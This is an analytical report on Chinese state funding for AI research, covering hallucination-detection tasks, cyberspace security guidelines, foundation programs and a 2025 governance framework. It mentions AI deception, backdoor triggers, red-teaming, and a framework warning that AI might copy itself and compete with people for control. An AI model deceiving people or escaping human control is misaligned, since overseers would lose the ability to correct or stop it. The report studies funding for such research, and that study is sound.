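Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests the rate of false citations varies widely. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental health. Of its 176 citations, 35 (20%) were invented, and 45% of the real ones contained errors such as a wrong date or page number. At that 20% rate of invention, 1,000 citations would include about 200 invented ones. A tool that was right 90% of the time would flag 180 of them and 80 genuine ones, so 69% of its flags would be correct.

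Human authors usually remove most of the errors before publication. In January 2026, the company GPTZero reported that it had checked the 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of them. If each paper has 50 references, about one reference in 2,400 was invented. A tool that met the target in the weaker sense would find 90 of the invented citations but wrongly flag about 24,000 genuine ones. A conference could use such a tool only if it raised far fewer false alarms.

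The difficulty of the 90% target also depends on what counts as a false citation. If only citations to nonexistent papers count, a team can probably reach 90% by searching large catalogs, although old books and papers in small journals would cause false alarms. The target is harder to reach if citations to real papers that do not support the claim also count. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30% of the individual statements in GPT-4o's answers to medical questions lacked support in the cited source, even when the model could search the web. Their automatic checker agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors about 88% of the time, slightly below the project office's target.

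These studies used GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. Newer models probably invent fewer papers, and newer checkers probably read sources more accurately, so 90% is a reasonable but not especially ambitious target for a two-year project.

The first two parts of task 4.1 were already an established research problem when the guideline appeared. NLPCC (2026), a conference on language processing, ran a competition on the reliability of scientific reports written with AI. One track tested whether a report's claims matched the experimental results, and the other tested whether its citations matched outside evidence. The first phase opened on 26 May, three weeks before the guideline was published. Neither track covered the more original parts of the task, which concern scientific mechanisms and whether an experiment could be done.

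Those parts are also harder to score, because experts may disagree about whether a new mechanism is plausible, whereas a citation either exists or does not. A tool that rejects everything outside present knowledge would catch many errors but also reject some real discoveries. The guideline's main purpose is to produce correct but surprising ideas, yet the office set no limit on how many of them the tool may reject.

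### Three teams and the four-to-one rule

The project office planned to fund three teams for task 4.1 and have them compete from the start, in a "horse race". Usually a second team gets money only if it nearly ties with the first and uses a different method. In the *2026 Guideline for Joint Research and Demonstration Projects*, from a Key R&D program on international cooperation, two teams nearly tie if they get the same share of votes and both score above 85, less than one point apart.

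The three teams could try different methods. One might compare a model's claims with a database of scientific knowledge, another might train a second model to criticize the first, and a third might run simulations. According to the June notice, the office assesses projects at key points and uses the results to decide on further support. Neither the notice nor the guideline sets a date for the first assessment or the number of teams that will receive support after it.

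The race also needs a common test. Each team has to build its own test set covering at least ten fields, so a higher score may only reflect easier questions. The office could solve this by testing each team's tool on the other two teams' test sets, or by keeping a separate set of questions that no team has seen, but it has not announced either.

Every team must also raise at least four yuan in matching funds for each yuan of central funds. The state would pay at most a fifth of the total, compared with up to a third for the 2020 AI security task. If all three teams received 10 million yuan each, together they would have to raise at least 120 million, with no guarantee that the state would support every team to the end.

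As under the Key R&D Program's 2016 rules, contributors must commit to providing the money, and other central grants do not count toward it. Local government grants for other projects do not count either. Companies that contribute must submit audited accounts for the past three years, which makes it difficult for young companies to take part.

Drug companies and developers of scientific AI would benefit from better error detection, so task 4.1 should attract investors more easily than the 2020 task did.

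All three toolkits must work on a shared platform that provides safety and trust services to other systems. The guideline does not name the "responsible unit" that directs how the results fit together. If that unit also develops the scientific agents in task 1.1, it will be in charge of both the agents and the tools that check them for mistakes.

### The cyberspace security major project

China also has a separate National Science and Technology Major Project on cyberspace security. Its *Third-Batch Guideline (Open Category)* has ten tasks for up to 12 three-year projects, and HKUST gives the application deadline as 1 September 2026. Most tasks concern conventional infrastructure, such as recovering from a state-level attack, protecting internet routing, and building safer processors and operating systems. None is mainly about the safety of AI models or agents, but AI appears in several.

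Task 3.7, on cloud computing, has the only indicator in the ten tasks that deals with a large model's own behavior. The system must recognize and block abnormal behavior by large models with more than 90% accuracy. The guideline does not define "abnormal", which could cover anything from leaking a password to unusually heavy use of a processor.

The same task sets more precise targets for privacy. It requires training and running models on encrypted data, with protection both from participants who only inspect what they receive and from those who break the rules. In the second case, the model may lose at most 1% of its accuracy and must take less than five times as long to answer as in the first. MOST's 2022 task on distributed learning allowed a 3% loss for encrypted data and set no separate targets for the two cases. The new targets are therefore a clear advance, although meeting them would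 not make the models' answers any safer.

Task 3.9 covers confidential computing, which relies on trusted hardware to keep data private. Teams must use confidential computing to run language models with at least seven billion parameters on at least two kinds of Chinese AI chip. Many companies use models of this size, although the largest open models are far bigger.

Task 3.10 covers deep-space networks, including AI on board satellites. One threat is an attack that drains a satellite's power by making a model do unnecessary calculations. The task also requires a model that detects unknown attacks and can withstand deliberate hardware errors, theft of its parameters and attempts to discover its training data.

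Two other tasks use language models to make ordinary software safer. In task 3.3, the models write rules for finding weaknesses in code. In task 3.8, they must automatically prove at least 30% of the theorems that arise in the formal verification of real software. In the 2020 AI security task, by contrast, engineers were to prove things about neural networks.

The software targets show why such help is welcome. The team must verify more than 50,000 lines of code and may write up to ten lines of proof by hand for each one. The 30% target already looks low. In November 2026, ScienceNet, a Chinese science news site, reported that the community around Lean, a program for checking proofs, had confirmed an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Proofs about software are usually longer and more tedious than proofs in number theory, but AI should be well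 suited to that kind of work.

The matching requirements are also lower for much of this work. Task 3.8, on proving that an operating system is secure, requires one yuan of matching funds for each yuan of central funds, so the state pays for up to half of the research. The cloud task requires 1.12 yuan for each yuan of central funds. Only the three tasks on critical infrastructure have the four-to-one minimum that applies to the AI megaproject's research on hallucinations in AI scientist systems, where the state pays for at most a fifth.

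The guideline also helps explain what "open" (*gongkai*) means in this project. It lists each task's secrecy level as "open" and separately states that teams will compete openly for the money, so an open task is one that is not secret. Tasks on attacking or defending AI models may exist in a classified list or in the first two batches.

### The 15th Five-Year Plan

Neither guideline mentions the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026 to 2030), but both are consistent with its direction. The Party's Central Committee adopted recommendations for the plan in October 2025, and the legislature approved the plan itself in March 2026, three months before the AI guideline appeared.

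In the recommendations, the Central Committee called for AI to lead a change in how scientists do research. The AI guideline sets out agents, data and computing platforms for this purpose. Task 4.1 addresses a danger of the policy. If AI produces hypotheses and papers several times faster, scientists will have less time to check each one, and false results could enter the data that later systems learn from.

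The committee also listed AI, networks, data, space and several others as new fields in which China should strengthen its national security. The cyberspace security project covers networks and data in detail and has a task on deep space, but in its open tasks, AI is mostly something that runs on a secure computer or helps to secure one.

The recommendations for governing AI are to improve laws, policies, rules of use and ethical guidelines. This is work for legislators and regulators, and the passage includes no recommendation for research on how to test or control a model. Task 4.1 therefore follows more naturally from the plan's goals for science than from its policy on AI safety.

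## How large a place safety had, and which problems were missing

The AI megaproject has had few tasks like the one on hallucinations. The tasks are known for five of its guidelines, from 2018 to 2026. Of these 81 tasks, only four are mainly about making AI safer, more secure or more trustworthy.

### Counting the tasks

A task counts here only if its main object is the safety, security, privacy or trustworthiness of AI itself, which excludes tasks that use AI to protect something else. For example, MOST's 2020 guideline includes one task on social risks, with data from at least 100,000 public sources in 20 languages, and another on risks in financial trading. Both might make the country more secure, but neither requires the team to test whether the AI is safe.

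A looser rule also counts any task with at least one research item or indicator on these subjects. The last column of the table gives the maximum number of projects each guideline allows.

| Guideline | Tasks | Strict rule | Looser rule | Safety projects under the strict rule, out of all projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 0 | 3 | 0 of 39 |
| 2020 | 22 | 1 | 4 | Up to 2 of 60 |
| 2021 | 21 | 1 | 6 | Up to 2 of 50 |
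| 2022 | 16 | 1 | 4 | Up to 2 of 53 |
| 2025, first batch | Not public | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2026, first open batch | 6 | 1 | 2 | Up to 3 of 43 |
| Total | 81 | 4 | 19 | Up to 9 of 245 |

The first batch of 2025 has no count because the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology announced it without listing the tasks.

The strict rule counts 5% of the tasks and the looser one 23%. Even the strict rule requires some judgment. It excludes the 2020 task on shared driving, which has "safe and trustworthy" in its title but is mostly about building a better driving system. Including that task would raise the total from four to five. The 2022 law task counts because it concerns trustworthy AI, but someone interested only in technical research would leave it out, lowering the total to three.

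The looser rule is much more sensitive to wording. MOST's 2021 guideline has a task on training large groups of AI agents by trial and error, whose research content includes "safe interaction". The team had to train at least 1,000 agents in three or more settings and run at least 10% faster than standard software, but had no safety target. Another 2021 task counts because a computing unit for unmanned systems must encrypt its models, which protects the owner from theft but doesn't make the machine safer for people. Three more tasks that year use *anquan* or *kexin* for a chip, shared health data and a model that schedules emergency supplies. Adding them would raise the 2021 count from six to nine.

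Some passing mentions of safety are more promising. The 2021 task on causal reasoning, which allowed up to four projects, was meant to make models safer and more robust by removing false correlations. A network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may learn to recognize the grass and then miss a cow on a beach. A method that finds the real cause of a label would prevent many such failures, including some dangerous ones. But MOST set indicators only for generalization and explainability, so it is hard to say how much safety research the task funded.

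The share of safety tasks seems to jump from about 6% in 2022 to 17% in 2026, but the 2026 batch had only six tasks, so one task makes a large difference. Measured by the number of possible projects, the share rose from about 4% to 7%. The 2026 batch was also devoted to AI for science, so later batches may look quite different.

### Why the count does not give spending

MOST offered 2.44 billion yuan of central funds in the four AI guidelines from 2018 to 2022. If every task in a guideline had received the same amount, the three safety tasks would have received about 80 million yuan, or 3% of the total. This estimate is poor because the tasks differ so much in cost. A study of AI law, for example, probably received less than the average because it needs no chip factory or hospital trial.

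MOST's 2022 guideline budgets 40 million yuan for young scientists working on more general AI, one of the few published budgets for a single task. That leaves an average of 29 million yuan for each of the other 15 tasks. The young scientists could choose safety as one of their subjects, so the strict count may miss some safety research.

A topic's share of tasks can differ greatly from its share of the budget. In MOST's 2021 guideline for the Cyberspace Security Governance program, one of the 15 tasks, or about 7%, was on defending AI models. That task received 6 million of the 255 million yuan, or 2.4%.

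Matching funds also make the comparison harder. Central funds can cover the full cost of a project under the law task, but only a third under the 2020 and 2021 security tasks and a fifth under the 2026 task. Safety's share of central funds can therefore differ a lot from its share of total spending.

The count also excludes other programs. Under the strict rule, Cyberspace Security Governance had one qualifying task of 15 in 2021 and two of 26 in 2022, on distributed learning and on evaluating AI models. So in some years this program did as much for AI security as the megaproject.

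### Four problems without a task

The megaproject's four safety tasks cover attacks, verification, privacy, law and factual error. In most of this work, the harm comes from an attacker, a leak or a mistake. Researchers who study the most capable models, known as frontier models, also worry about systems that are competent but pursue the wrong goal or give dangerous help. Their main subjects are alignment with human intentions, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and loss of control. None of the 81 tasks is about any of these, although several address closely related problems.

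"Alignment" in the title of the 2026 task refers to scientific mechanisms, so it does not count as work on AI alignment. A closer match is the 2022 task on cooperation between people and machines, where MOST wanted models of human intentions based on "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else thinks and wants. The purpose was efficiency, and the team had to complete joint tasks at least 20% faster and reduce users' mental effort by 10%. A machine needs to understand what a person wants in order to help, but it could also use that understanding to deceive them.

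MOST may also have unintentionally funded work similar to one alignment method. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed having two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. They hoped the judge could supervise systems that know more than any person, because each debater would have a reason to expose the other's errors. In a 2021 medical task, MOST wanted AI agents to debate difficult cases with doctors and patients, using evidence for and against each diagnosis. The task required at least 3,000 real medical records and a double-blind test in which mixed groups of doctors and machines scored higher than groups of doctors alone. This test shows whether debate improves the diagnosis, but not whether a doctor would notice an agent arguing persuasively for the wrong one, which is what matters for supervision.

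A model deceives people when it gives them a false belief because this helps it reach a goal. No task includes a test that gives a model a reason to hide something and checks whether it lies when questioned, but MOST twice funded research on settings where deception is an advantage. MOST's 2018 guideline has a task on games with incomplete information, including contests between people and machines. In poker, which is a game of this kind, a program that learns to win learns to bluff. A 2022 task, with up to five projects, was for game-playing systems that learn and evolve by themselves, in at least one cooperative and one non-cooperative setting. MOST asked for an interface that explains the system's decisions, which might help an operator catch a bluff, but it set no target for honesty.

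Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack. For instance, testers can give two groups of non-experts a harmless laboratory problem that resembles one step in making a weapon, and let only one group use the model. If that group does much better, the model is giving real help. The lack of such tests is most striking in the AI project office's 2026 guideline, which funds agents for chemistry, drug discovery and biological breeding and requires that at least 30,000 researchers use them. The office wanted the agents to run "safely" when a larger system assigns their work, but it did not require any test of what a malicious user could do with them.

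Loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop a system, is the only one of the four that appears by name. The 2018 task on keeping people involved in a machine's decisions uses the term for a system that meets a situation beyond its abilities. Later guidelines include several systems that change themselves, which are harder to control. In 2022, for example, MOST wanted an AI chip that reorganizes its own circuits within 10 microseconds. No person can approve a change at that speed, so the limits would have to be set in advance. The indicators cover speed, energy use and endurance, but not which changes the chip may make or how an operator could reverse them.

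The megaproject's overall aim has also changed. From 2018 to 2022, MOST promised in every guideline to deal properly with the "new problems and new challenges" that AI might bring. In 2026, the project office replaced this with the aim of establishing fairly complete AI laws and ethical norms. The old phrase was broad enough to include technical problems that nobody had yet identified. The office also named national defense among the fields where AI should spread.

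### Alignment and red-teaming at the science foundation

The National Natural Science Foundation went further in late 2024. Its guide to the special program *Frontier Exploration of Data Science and Artificial Intelligence* listed incomplete governance and safety rules among the weaknesses of Chinese AI. Three of the program's 12 research directions are on governance and safety.

Under Direction 3.1, teams were to study the security and privacy risks that arise when an agent built on a large model perceives its surroundings, makes plans or works with other agents, and to create a way to measure those risks. The direction came a year and a half before the megaproject's hallucination task, which also covers errors that spread between agents.

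In direction 3.2, the foundation wanted to know why models are fragile. One approach is to reverse-engineer individual neurons to find out what they do. For example, a researcher who finds the neurons that respond to a hidden trigger may be able to disable the trigger without retraining the whole model. The direction also includes watermarks to protect a model's owner, and methods for detecting and correcting abnormal behavior.

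Direction 3.3 lists safety alignment, value alignment, red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave), recognizing AI-generated content, and testing models for unfair treatment. This is the clearest request for alignment research in any of these Chinese funding documents, but the foundation let applicants address only part of a direction. A team could win funding under 3.3 for detecting fake videos without doing any alignment research.

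The wording also doesn't specify whose values a model should follow or what a red team should look for. Testers might look for insults, politically forbidden statements, help with a cyberattack, or all of these. The stated aim is to avoid ethical risks and achieve fairness, which suggests that harmful content was a larger concern than weapons or loss of control.

| Problem | AI megaproject, 2018 to 2026 | Foundation's 2024 program |
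|---|---|---|
| Attacks on models | Tasks in 2020 and 2021 | Attacks on agents and fragile models |
| Verification | Task in 2020 | Incomplete verification named as a problem |
| Privacy | Task in 2021 | Privacy risks of agents |
| Law | Task in 2022 | None |
| Factual error | Task in 2026 | More reliable training data and fewer hallucinations |
| Alignment with human intentions | None | Safety and value alignment |
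| Deception by models | None | None by name; detection of abnormal behavior |
| Dangerous-capability tests | None | Red-teaming, with no capabilities named |
| Loss of control | One phrase in 2018 | A general aim of controllable models |

The foundation planned a modest 35 million yuan in direct funding for 10 to 15 projects, or 2 to 3 million each on average. If the three safety directions received a quarter of this, they would have received about 9 million yuan in total, roughly a third of the average for a single task in the megaproject's 2020 guideline. With so few projects for 12 directions, the foundation may have funded only one team on alignment, or none.

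Other aims in the same program could conflict with safety. Direction 2.2 was meant to give large models personalities and make them more human-like, so that they could sense users' emotions and improve users' moods and behavior. The foundation suggested testing this in psychological counseling. The same abilities could make lonely people dependent on a model, but the foundation did not list dependence among the problems to study in that direction.

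### The 2025 governance framework

China's main cybersecurity standards body, National Technical Committee 260, warned of this kind of dependence the following year. It released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 on 15 September 2025, a year after the first version. The committee said progress in AI had gone "beyond expectation", citing powerful reasoning models and small open models that almost anyone can run (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*).

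The committee named several of the problems missing from the megaproject. It warned that models learn basic facts about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from their training data, that tools for searching outside documents can add more, and that terrorists could use such a system to design or make a weapon. It also said AI might one day improve suddenly, acquire resources by itself, copy itself and compete with people for control. A new principle calls for preventing loss of control, and an appendix requires ultimate human control and value alignment.

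Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called the change a "major leap" in the logic of governance, because the aim was now to keep the technology under human control and protect humanity's long-term survival. Jiang reports that Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology read the new principle similarly.

These statements are much stronger than anything in the research guidelines. But a standards committee does not award research grants, so laboratories take up its concerns only if a funding body turns them into tasks. The AI project office had nine months to do this before its June 2026 guideline. It funded agents for chemistry and drug discovery, where the committee's warning about weapons clearly applies, but made factual errors the subject of the safety task.

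The office may have funded hallucination research first because factual errors are common today and fairly easy to measure, whereas an AI that competes with people for control is still hypothetical. That is reasonable, but it is a weaker argument for leaving out misuse, because testers can already measure whether a model helps with dangerous chemistry.

### Does China fund AI safety seriously?

Brian Tse, who heads Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organization, argued in *Time* in August 2025 that China takes AI safety seriously. He cited warnings by Chinese leaders, a rapid increase in national AI standards, and a doubling of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in little more than a year. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had reached a similar but more cautious view in August 2024. He saw signs that Chinese scientists and officials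 considered safety worth a real technical investment, but thought their concern was also linked to international competition and the desire for faster progress.

The funding record gives this view some support. Every known AI guideline since 2020 has included a safety task, and the Cyberspace Security Governance program and the foundation have funded related work. Provinces also contribute. Fujian's science department (2025), for example, offered 2 million yuan for an 18-month data security project that includes finding weaknesses in AI models and assessing the models' security. Most of these sources are outside the megaproject.

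However, the sums are small, and several funders may be supporting the same research. Zhejiang University's testing platform AIcert, for example, had several public funders, and a reader who found it in each funder's reports could easily mistake it for several platforms. Papers and standards are also indirect evidence, since a university can produce more safety papers without a new safety grant.

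It is also hard to decide which research counts as safety research. The foundation has a long-running program on explainable AI, and its 2026 guide still lists poor robustness and poor explainability as basic problems of deep learning. Progress on either would help people find and correct dangerous errors. But CSET's introduction to *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program*, its translation of the previous year's guide, describes the program as basic research on several kinds of AI, with new uses in physics, health and materials, but not as safety research. The foundation connected the program with a "dominant position" for China in international competition. Counting all of the program's funding as safety funding would greatly overstate safety funding.

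The less favorable view is that China's main research programs treat frontier risks as a side issue. An article for Carnegie by Scott Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest (June 2025) gives this view some indirect support. They studied the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, and described a network of existing institutions that mainly represented China abroad. They did not study research grants, but the megaproject's record fits the same pattern of official concern without a large public research program. The best evidence for this view is that none of the 81 tasks covers any of the four frontier problems. Timing alone does not easily explain this, since the 2026 guideline appeared after the framework, the Politburo's study session on AI and several years of debate about frontier models.

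A topic missing from the open guidelines may still have been funded. The 2025 tasks are not public, other tasks may be classified, and officials can assign work directly to an institute. Public money can also reach laboratories without competition. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks in July 2025. The laboratory also tested models for strategic deception, self-replication, and the ability to help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. At least one public institution was working on deception, dangerous capabilities and loss of control, while the known megaproject guidelines had no task on any of them.

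This example seriously weakens the claim that China neglects frontier risks altogether, but it weakens the narrower claim about the main programs much less. A laboratory that chooses its own research can stop testing for deception whenever its priorities change, and outsiders cannot see how much money the tests receive. A guideline task would commit a team to the work for several years and specify results that someone has to check.

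The foundation's 2024 projects, due to end on 31 December 2026, may provide better evidence. The foundation usually publishes the titles and final summaries of the projects it funds, and those for direction 3.3 should show whether the winners worked on alignment and red-teaming or only on recognizing AI-generated content.
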